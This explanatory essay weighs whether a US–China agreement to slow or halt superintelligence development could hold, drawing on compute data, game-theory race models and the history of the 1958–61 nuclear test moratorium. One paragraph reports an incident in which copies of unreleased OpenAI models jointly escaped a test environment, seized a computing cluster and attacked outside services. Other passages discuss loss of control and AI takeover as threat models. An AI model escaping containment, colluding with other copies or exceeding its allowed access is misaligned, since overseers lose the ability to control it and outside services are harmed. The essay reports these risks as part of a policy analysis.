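# Slowing or Halting the Development of Superintelligence: Whether a Deal Between the United States and China Could Hold

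## What a slowdown and a moratorium are

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, but several companies are trying to, and some researchers and company heads want governments to agree to delay it. They propose either a slowdown or a moratorium. A slowdown would let AI capabilities keep advancing, but no faster than a shared limit. A moratorium, also called a halt or a shutdown, would stop the advance until stated conditions are met. Either would have to bind the United States and China, which lead the field by a wide margin and do not trust each other.

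Detailed drafts exist for both a moratorium and a slowdown. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty for a moratorium. MIRI's *Summary* condenses the treaty's fifteen articles. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, published Plan A, a US–China slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*.

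### Frontier AI, compute and the intelligence explosion

Frontier AI means the most capable general systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI do much of that work, and all five are American companies or parts of American companies.

The main physical input to AI is compute, the computing power used to train and run it. Analysts measure compute in chips, usually converted to an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, or in arithmetic operations, called FLOP. They usually measure the size of a training run by the total FLOP it uses. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) FLOP by 2025, the first of which was OpenAI's GPT-4.

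The stock of hardware has since outgrown that scale. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. One million is enough to run dozens of trainings the size of GPT-4's at the same time. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between research and inference, which means running finished models for users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. So a cap on the size of a single training run would leave a good deal of research untouched, and a complete stop to research would still leave about half of the machines in use.

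An intelligence explosion is the rapid acceleration that could follow once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Better systems would speed up research, which would produce still better systems, and each round would take less time than the last. If that happened, a lead of a few months might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for a single state or group to overpower all others. This possibility explains much of the fear of coming second.

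Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most direct figure for how much AI research is already done by AI. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the same release, dates the figure to August 2026 and puts the February share at under 1%. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, sorted them into a tree of 542 kinds of work, had Claude study how staff carried them out, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the degree of automation. The 26% is therefore one company's estimate, graded by its own product, and it doesn't measure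 how much faster the work goes.

The evidence on speed is thinner. A 2026 review by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found conflicting results. Anthropic's own benchmarks put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent testing showed no recent speed-up as of August. IFP notes that even full automation might only sustain the present trend if data runs short or if gains in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, don't carry over to messier work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that the details could help other developers. An agreement to limit the speed of AI research would need this information from every party.

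### From pacing to a ban

A deal can restrict the speed of progress, the scale of training, the research itself, or the production of chips. A slowdown by definition limits speed, but there is no agreed way to measure it, so negotiators would probably have to limit it through the other three. Scale is the easiest to specify, as a maximum number of FLOP per training run, but a fixed cap becomes less effective as better methods produce the same ability from less compute. The MIRI draft therefore pairs a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level that GPT-4 passed, with limits on research into more efficient training and on the making of advanced chips. A slowdown can be less strict on all of these, allowing chip factories to run and training runs to grow on a schedule.

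The proposals differ as much in duration as in strictness. Some would end on a set date, some when a condition is met, and some only when the parties decide to end them.

| Point on the scale | What the parties restrict | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | The riskiest automated AI research, once it passes a threshold | As long as the risk stays above the threshold | Safety work that makes further automation acceptable |
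| Slowdown to a date | The speed at which capabilities advance | Years (to 2040 in Plan A) | The agreed date |
| Conditional pause | All frontier development | Until a stated condition holds | Evidence that the condition holds |
| Capability ceiling | Any system above an agreed level of ability | As long as the parties keep the ceiling | A joint decision to raise it |
| Indefinite ban | Large training runs, research towards superintelligence, usually chips as well | No end date | Amendment or withdrawal |

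"Pacing" is the newest of these words and the vaguest. It spread after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a July 2026 letter urging the US government to help develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. IFP objects that the term could cover almost any policy and proposes an if-then version. Governments would first specify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, incentives would push it to shift chips and staff towards applying existing AI or making further automation safer. This is the mildest form of pacing, and it limits an acceleration that has not clearly begun, so AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

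A conditional pause is stricter than a slowdown while it lasts. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a global, verifiable pause. This is a weaker position than wanting the pause itself, and people on both sides of the argument sometimes confuse the two.

A capability ceiling can work as a slowdown or a moratorium, depending on how close the best systems are to it. Development continues while they are well below the ceiling and stops once they reach it. The labels are also used loosely. In coverage of Plan A, Axios describes companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely", while Semafor describes a temporary pause of a couple of years. The most restrictive version is an indefinite ban like MIRI's. It would still allow AI with narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation,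 and MIRI presents it as a way to allow time for research into building superhuman systems safely.

### What the time would be for

Supporters of delay disagree about how bad the danger is. MIRI takes the extreme position that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe, because the builders would lose control of it. The AI Futures Project also fears loss of control, along with concentrated power, mass job loss and governments having too little time to make policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote Plan A, told Axios that if superhuman AI arrived later, society would have more time to prepare and to work on these problems.

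There is now some direct evidence of loss of control, though on a small scale. According to IFP, in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident shows that developers cannot always contain the systems they have. It falls far short of establishing MIRI's forecast, which concerns systems that do not exist yet and rests on argument.

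Misuse is the danger that people would use AI to cause mass harm. IFP points out that current models can already design working viral genomes and beat human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. If capabilities in such fields jumped every week or every day, defenders would have no time to catch up. IFP also worries about concentrated power, though it calls this risk speculative. A company that automated its own research might keep far stronger models for itself than it sold to the public, and could use that gap to gain great economic power or an edge in cyber operations and mass persuasion. MIRI stresses the danger of war alongside extinction. A state that saw a rival's superintelligence project as a mortal threat might attack it before it was finished, and MIRI presents its treaty partly as an alternative to such an attack.

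Opponents of delay make three main arguments. The first is that delay could forgo the benefits of more advanced AI, such as faster growth and new cures. IFP also warns of this, although it favours preparing for pacing. The strength of this argument depends on the deal. Semafor's writer argues that existing models could drive years of growth even if frontier development stopped at once, provided that companies kept building data centres. That answers the concern about growth fairly well, but it is a weaker answer for any cures that need models the deal would prohibit.

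Another argument against a slowdown is that it would give up a lead the United States may not regain. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, describes AI as a strategic contest with China and predicts that the United States will hold 80% of global computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead. The lead can also be a reason to slow down, since a country that is well ahead can lose some time and still be ahead. IFP wants to extend the American lead for that reason.

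Some also doubt that the danger is real. The critics of Plan A whom Semafor calls accelerationists reject the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* raises a more modest doubt. It suggests that automated research might only bring the familiar kind of progress sooner, which may matter less than many in the industry believe, or might change the nature of AI altogether. IFP finds the risks plausible but hard to evaluate on existing evidence. This uncertainty favours the milder end of the scale, where a false alarm does little harm, unless progress would accelerate too fast for anyone to tighten the rules in time.

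### Why the United States and China

Control over advanced chips is the main reason a deal between two countries could cover most of the world's frontier AI. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines TSMC uses to do so. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon. A government that wants to count the world's AI chips or stop their production can therefore start with a handful of firms. But TSMC and ASML are headquartered outside both the United States and China, so halting chip production would probably also require cooperation from Taiwan and the Netherlands.

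Most of the finished chips go to the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, estimates from customs data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The gap is widening, and the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, but many of them are weaker models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

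Other estimates differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, counting by owner rather than by country of arrival. In September, Li (2026) reported in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China's share of global computing capacity at 21% and the United States' share at 46%. Wu did not limit these figures to AI chips, which probably explains much of the difference from Epoch AI's estimate.

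Smuggling makes China's total compute harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of the country's compute. An inspector who started from official sales records would miss these chips, which would be enough for many training runs on the scale of GPT-4's if someone gathered them in one place.

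The imbalance also affects what each side could accept. If both countries froze their compute at current levels, China would stay far behind for as long as the deal lasted, but if they equalized it, the United States would give up the lead that Bessent and others regard as the point of the contest. Worldwide, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a treaty that took three years to negotiate would have to govern a much larger stock than existed when talks began.

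### How an agreement can fail

Covert cheating means staying in the agreement while secretly breaking it. A party could run a covert project, such as a hidden data centre where researchers continue banned training. Verification, the process by which the parties check each other's compliance, is meant to catch this. The cheater gains only while the project stays hidden, so the danger depends on how small a useful project can be and how long it needs.

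Breakout is the open or sudden abandonment of an agreement to gain a lead before others can respond. It depends more on speed than on secrecy. The risk grows with the compute overhang, the computing power that accumulates while its most dangerous use is banned. A country with many data centres serving ordinary users could switch them to frontier training soon after leaving the agreement. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, during which the other parties may act to remove the withdrawing country's means of building superintelligence, but a government planning a breakout has no reason to give notice.

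An agreement can also fail without any identifiable breach if support for it gradually declines. The costs of a delay are visible every year in forgone products and profits, but no one can observe a catastrophe that the delay prevented. A new government may not share the fear that led its predecessor to sign. As methods improve, a fixed limit on compute also permits increasingly capable systems, so the parties have to keep tightening it to hold capabilities in check. In the MIRI draft, a technical body proposes these changes, and the United States and China can each veto them. A government that had lost interest could therefore block updates to the limit without breaching the treaty.

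## Why rivals who fear the same danger may still race

Whether a government gains by slowing down depends partly on what its rival does, and it has to choose before it knows what that will be. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, ranks the possible results for each side with numbers called payoffs, where higher is better. The payoffs in this section are illustrations, because nobody has measured how much the United States or China values coming first or avoiding a disaster. Much of the disagreement about a deal comes from different guesses about these two values.

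### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two states each choose to halt or to race. If both halt, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2, because they share the danger and neither is sure of winning. If only one races, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

| Own choice | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 4 | 0 |
| Race, expecting a prize | 6 | 2 |
| Race, expecting disaster if alone | 3 | 2 |

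If the rival halts, a state gets 6 by racing and 4 by halting. If the rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and 0 by halting. Racing is better either way, so both states race and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if both had halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a state certain that its rival would halt would still do better by racing.

Now suppose that a lone racer also expects disaster, so that racing alone is worth only 3. With the other payoffs unchanged, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to the plan. Whether both states are halting or both are racing, neither gains by switching alone. Either outcome can therefore last, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

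Let p be the chance that the rival halts. Halting is worth 4p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals p + 2. Halting is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3. A state that puts the chance at 60% gets 2.4 from halting and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though it would prefer that both halt.

Opponents of a treaty usually describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that breaking out of a deal would be too easy and too rewarding. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that a state can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. The loser of the race could not retaliate, so Ash thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above half.

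The essay's calculation shows when building alone is worse than mutual restraint. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm of a disaster and d the probability of disaster. A state that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − d)W − dD, while its payoff is 0 if nobody builds. Building alone is therefore worse once d exceeds W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Ash's figure of 50% is right only if W and D are equal.

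The harm of losing doesn't affect that threshold, but it does affect how much trust a state needs before it halts. Suppose there is a 20% chance of disaster, and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, then under the essay's model a state should halt once it is 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it has to be 71% sure. Ash's worry about the loser's fate is therefore a reason to want good verification, but it doesn't turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

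### When cheating on a signed deal pays

A treaty adds inspection and punishment to these games. Let B be the gain from cheating that nobody detects in time, C the value of complying, L the loss if the other side catches the cheater, and q the chance of timely detection. A cheater expects (1 − q)B − qL, so cheating pays when

(1 − q)B − qL > C.

The left side equals B − q(B + L), so the deal can hold only if q is at least (B − C)/(B + L).

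Suppose a state gains 20 by complying with the deal (C) and loses 60 if it is caught cheating (L). If undetected cheating would gain it 100 (B), the chance of detection needed to deter it is 80/160, or 0.5. If B is 1,000, the required chance rises to 980/1,060, or about 0.92, even though the treaty, inspectors and penalties are the same. Leaders who believe superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage believe that B is enormous, and as B grows, the required chance of detection approaches certainty. The belief has this effect even if it is false. A deal that was stable when it was signed could therefore become unstable if leaders on one side came to expect an intelligence explosion.

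Harsher punishment can make up for weak detection, but it has to grow with the prize. With B at 1,000, a detection rate of 0.5 is enough only if L rises from 60 to 960, a loss few ordinary sanctions would impose.

Fear of disaster also discourages cheating, because a cheater runs the same technical risks as anyone else. Suppose that the hidden project worth 1,000 has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in which the cheater would lose 5,000. Its expected gain falls to 900 − 500 = 400, and the required chance of detection falls to 0.83. That is still a demanding standard, and how near inspectors could come to it is a technical matter. They would also have to find the project before it produced a decisive advantage, because after that the other side could no longer impose the penalty L.

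### What the published race models find

In the oldest model of the race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and none can stop. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

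If capability varies over the same range as safety, the teams are fully hostile (an enmity of 1) and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the formulas give two teams a 50% chance of disaster and five teams 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. If two fully hostile teams learn how capable they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts back on safety to stay ahead. This complicates a treaty, because inspectors might reveal each side's progress as well as whether it is complying. However, Armstrong and colleagues do not model promises, and inspectors could in principle confirm that a data centre is idle without learning how good its owner's models are.

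*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace, and exactly one develops AGI first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, which represents accidents, misuse and war.

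The temptation to accelerate is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the difference in value between the first prize and the second. Suppose the first prize is worth 100, the second is worth 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. The temptation is then 0.3 × 80 = 24. If the shared harm from accelerating is below 24, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 24, both can keep to the baseline pace, because neither gains by accelerating alone. The game models a slowdown rather than a moratorium, since somebody builds AGI in every version of it.

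Abraham and colleagues also repeat the game over many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Until one does, both countries earn ordinary returns from AI. If steady development brings better returns than racing, cooperation is easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. When each round has a 5% chance of producing AGI, the ordinary returns count 19 times as much relative to the final prize as when the chance is 50%. If that is right, a slowdown would be easiest to keep in its early years and hardest near the end, when the systems are most dangerous. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

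*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If those assumptions are right, an American project could provoke the kind of preventive attack that MIRI warns of. A system able to defeat any army would also be the worst kind to lose control of, and the sudden leap in ability needed for such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if control worked, the few people in charge would hold overwhelming power over their own country, undermining the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

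Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and restraint alone 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint pays when 10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p), which means p must be at least one in nine. This is why they think that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. But the result depends on the value of 10 for mutual restraint, which they argue for but do not measure.

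Another of their examples shows why a state might still race. Suppose the United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as fatal as losing control of its own. It faces a 10% risk of ruin if it builds and a 20% risk if it waits, so it builds. A treaty would change this decision only if it brought the 20% below 10%. This gives verification a fairly precise target, and the need to meet it is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that rational states would need little enforcement.

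Their argument is strongest against someone who is certain that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. Someone who expects a smaller advantage has less to fear from a race, but also less reason to run one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning would bring complete domination, and they list several routes to catastrophe that a race would make more likely, including preventive war and takeover by AI. They add that a rival decides whether to race partly in response to what the other side does. Racing might be justified against an opponent who was certain to race, but a state that starts racing makes its opponent more likely to do the same.

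They also present the stronger opposing arguments. One is that research on controlling AI may need more capable systems, both to study and to use as researchers. In that case, delay would improve safety less than its supporters hope. This objection is stronger against a moratorium than against a slowdown, since a moratorium would leave safety researchers with the systems they already had.

### Fear of losing and fear of disaster

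In the bleakest of these models, from Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the possible disaster doesn't affect whether states deploy AGI once a race is on. A state about to deploy compares going first with letting its rival go first. Whoever deploys takes the prize if the system is safe, but both states are ruined if it isn't. Because the expected loss from ruin is the same either way, it cancels out of the comparison.

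Suppose that deployment costs 10, the system has a 50% chance of being safe and the winner takes everything. Going first beats going second when the prize exceeds 20. If ruin means a loss of 100 for each side, deployment is worth its risks only when the prize exceeds 120. If the loss is 1,000, the prize has to exceed 1,020. When the prize is between 20 and the higher threshold, each state deploys even though it expects a net loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A larger loss from ruin widens the region but does not change the prize at which states start to deploy. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that does not launch can expect to survive.

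Tan also finds that fear can speed up a race. A state that thinks itself more careful than its rival has an extra reason to go first, equal to the loss from ruin multiplied by the difference in the chance of ruin. If ruin would mean a loss of 1,000 and the state believes its own system is five percentage points less likely to cause it, the extra reason is worth 50. Deploying costs only 10, so the state would go first even if there were no prize.

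The risk of disaster cancels out in Tan's model because Tan assumes that if one state waits, its rival will deploy a system that is just as dangerous. Tan says that the model covers a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues model the choice made before one begins. If both states believe that an agreement will hold, each expects that nobody will deploy if it waits. Restraint then avoids the risk of disaster, so the risk no longer cancels out. Tan therefore gives a good reason to think that fear can't replace an agreement, but a weaker reason to think that an agreement is impossible. The model also describes the situation the two states would return to if a deal collapsed when both were close to superintelligence.

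One possible remedy in the model is to give the follower a larger share of the benefits. If the follower received 40%, the prize at which going first becomes attractive would rise from 20 to 100. With equal shares, no prize would be large enough. But the winner would have to hand over the follower's share after becoming strong enough to refuse.

### Whether each state would stop by itself

Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thinks the discussion should start with each government's own interests. He argues that neither the US government nor the Chinese Communist Party has an interest in losing its power to something a domestic company builds. Each would therefore ban uncontrollable AI at home for its own sake, and the two would then have a shared reason to extend the ban to everyone else. On this view,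 neither has banned it yet because their leaders haven't understood the danger.

If loss of control is certain, a state gains nothing by building superintelligence, whatever its rival does. It also gains little by stopping alone, because a rival's uncontrollable system would ruin it too. When the danger is less than certain, the rival's choice matters. A government that sees a one-in-ten chance of disaster may be willing to stop if its rival does, but not if the rival continues.

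*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with the value of winning, before a state prefers to pause. It assumes that a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a pausing state that wins has none. For two equally matched states, with a winner who takes everything and little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that the catastrophe must be about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good if the rival is also pausing, and about 8.9 times as bad if the rival is racing. Self-interest can therefore support a joint pause, but not a pause by one state alone, across the wide range of beliefs between those figures.

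It is harder to say what governments believe now. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly think losing control would be very harmful. They cite expert warnings, American polls, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park in 2023. These show concern, but most required little sacrifice from the signatories, and they don't show what a government would give up. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, and the group acknowledges that competition still dominates.

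Tegmark's case holds up against these objections in one respect, since a government has reasons to keep a private company from acquiring overwhelming power, whatever a rival government does. But the first government could act on those reasons by taking over the company's project, and the race would then continue under state control.

### The commitment problem

If the race is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, the two governments should be able to reach a deal through talks. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon thought it implausible that two states would miss the better outcome if coordination were the only obstacle. He attributed the difficulty to promises that a state would have reason to break later, which political scientists call the commitment problem.

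Suppose that two states dispute something worth 100, and that a war would leave each of them 10 worse off. One state is declining. It has a 50% chance of winning a war this year and a 10% chance next year. Fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to it now but will be worth only 10 − 10 = 0 next year, when its rival will be able to keep everything without provoking a war. The rising state would be willing to promise it 45 in return for peace, since that leaves 55 for itself, more than the 40 it could expect from fighting. But once the rising state has grown stronger, nothing will force it to keep the promise. The declining state knows this and fights now, although both would have been better off if the promise had been made and kept.

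Neither state in this example is greedy or mistaken about the other. In Fearon's account, the declining state acts because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. He sees some of this in 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing military power and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans. He doubts that such fears alone caused the war, but thinks they made Germany more willing to risk it.

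A party to an AI agreement that expected to fall behind would face the same choice. Acting now might mean openly breaking the agreement, starting a covert project or attacking the other side's data centres. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems contribute significantly to the risk of war before any state completes a superintelligence. *War as a Commitment Problem* traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power, and an intelligence explosion would be an extreme case of such a shift.

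States often keep agreements without outside enforcement because they will deal with each other again, and cheating now can bring retaliation later. Fearon explains why this fails when a single betrayal can be final. Two gunslingers may both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, which would leave the victim unable to retaliate. A decisive strategic advantage would put states in the same position, so decades of routine compliance with other treaties are limited evidence about whether states would comply with this one.

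Openness can reduce the problem. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, the scholars Debs and Monteiro show that if rivals can fully observe a military build-up that takes time to pay off, they can deter it before it shifts the balance of power. The danger of preventive war comes from build-ups that a state can hide or disguise. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a better training method could shift the balance without any new construction for rivals to observe.

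Rivals would also have less reason to race if the winner stood to gain less. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation. The owner would need either a first strike that destroyed all of the enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse, and the defender could respond with decoys, isolated computer networks or bombs smuggled into the attacker's cities. The threat of retaliation already keeps North Korea fairly safe from invasion, even though it is tiny beside the United States.

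If Fearon is right, the gain from cheating is nearer 100 than 1,000 in the earlier example, and detecting half of all cheating might be enough. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds. His argument also helps only if leaders accept it, as Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection. A government that believed its rival was about to escape nuclear deterrence would have the same motive to strike whether or not the belief was true.

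Sarah Kreps thinks the dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states can only guess at each other's progress. She concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Brundage, in the same collection, replies that speed itself is the danger because it makes developers cut corners. Kreps's argument is strongest against a long slowdown without good inspection, which would leave states guessing for longer.

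### Why the leader and the follower value a freeze differently

The United States has far more compute than China, and the side that is ahead wants a different agreement from the side that is behind. Most of the games so far leave out this difference because they model the two states as equals.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader pauses more readily than the follower. Suppose the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both sides made the same choice, with the other settings as before. It then does best to pause alongside a pausing rival however mild the catastrophe would be, and to pause even against a racing rival once the catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good. The follower does best to join the pause only when the catastrophe is about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. Between those two thresholds, the leader pauses and the follower races, because extra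 risk is the follower's best chance of catching up.

In this model, the leader is willing to wait because a pause only makes the contest safer. Someone still wins afterwards, and the leader keeps its 90% chance of winning. The model therefore describes a slowdown that keeps the competitors in the same order.

A moratorium with no end date is different because it cancels the contest. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* assumes that nobody wins if both sides refrain, and notes in a footnote that the likely winner may then prefer a mutual race to a mutual halt. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning barring disaster, losing is as bad as winning is good, and disaster is nine times as bad as losing, the leader prefers the race whenever the chance of disaster is below about 8%. The follower prefers the halt at any level of danger, since racing would probably end in either defeat or disaster.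 But while the chance of disaster is below 10%, either side would gain by building in secret if it were sure that the other had stopped, even if it preferred a mutual halt to a mutual race.

The leader gains more from a slowdown that protects its position, while the follower gains more from a halt that keeps both from reaching superintelligence. This assumes that both expect the leader to stay ahead. A Chinese government that expected its own chip industry to catch up would think a freeze locked in its weakness. An American government that expected China to catch up would find a freeze more attractive and would want it before the gap closed.

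The commitment problem makes the terms even harder to agree on. A slowdown that shifts the balance of power gives the side losing ground a reason to leave early, while it still has a chance. China would have that reason if the American lead grew each year, and the United States would have it if China were catching up. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength, as European powers did when they compensated each other for gains in territory. The equivalent in a slowdown would be adjusting each side's compute as the balance changed, and the United States would have to accept a smaller lead in return for a rival with less reason to cheat.

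## Arms control agreements that broke down, and why

Past agreements to limit dangerous technologies include examples of each way an AI deal could fail. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961 ended when the Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing. The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly violated it until the country collapsed. The Iran nuclear deal and New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear arsenals, both lost political support even though their inspections worked.

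### The nuclear test moratorium

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Public fear of the fallout put pressure on all three to stop. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests, and that summer scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether a ban could be verified. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (equal to a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor called for a visit to the site.

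The day after the scientists finished their report, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The suspension would start on 31 October, when treaty talks would begin. The resulting moratorium consisted of public statements, which each government could change on its own. It had no treaty, inspectors or penalties.

All three countries rushed through extra tests before the deadline, and the Soviet Union kept testing for a few days after it. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) said this released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would not test for the time being. Neither side then tested for almost three years.

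The commitments soon became looser. In 1959, *Time* reported that the United States and Britain had extended their suspensions to the end of the year and that the Soviet Union had promised not to test until another country did. On 29 December, Eisenhower let the American commitment lapse. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he declared the United States "free to resume" testing, promised to give notice first, and said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. Neither side's promises ruled out preparing for more tests.

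The treaty talks stalled over inspection. American officials wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, because instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Soviet officials called this spying, and they had some reason to. Burr and Montford show that Eisenhower's government also valued inspection as a way to open up Soviet society. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered his country's relative weakness. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had narrowed their differences to the number of inspections and the length of a pause in small underground tests. Then Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, ending the chance of an agreement at that May's summit.

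The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first bomb two days later. Ogle (1985), in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, counts 45 Soviet explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton (a million tons of TNT). The largest, at about 50 megatons, remains the most powerful bomb ever exploded. American intelligence judged in the week of the announcement that Soviet leaders had probably decided to resume in late July, after many months of contingency work at the test sites (State Department, *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate*, 1961). Herbert Scoville of the CIA thought that Soviet scientists had been working hard on new designs since 1958 (State Department, *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*).

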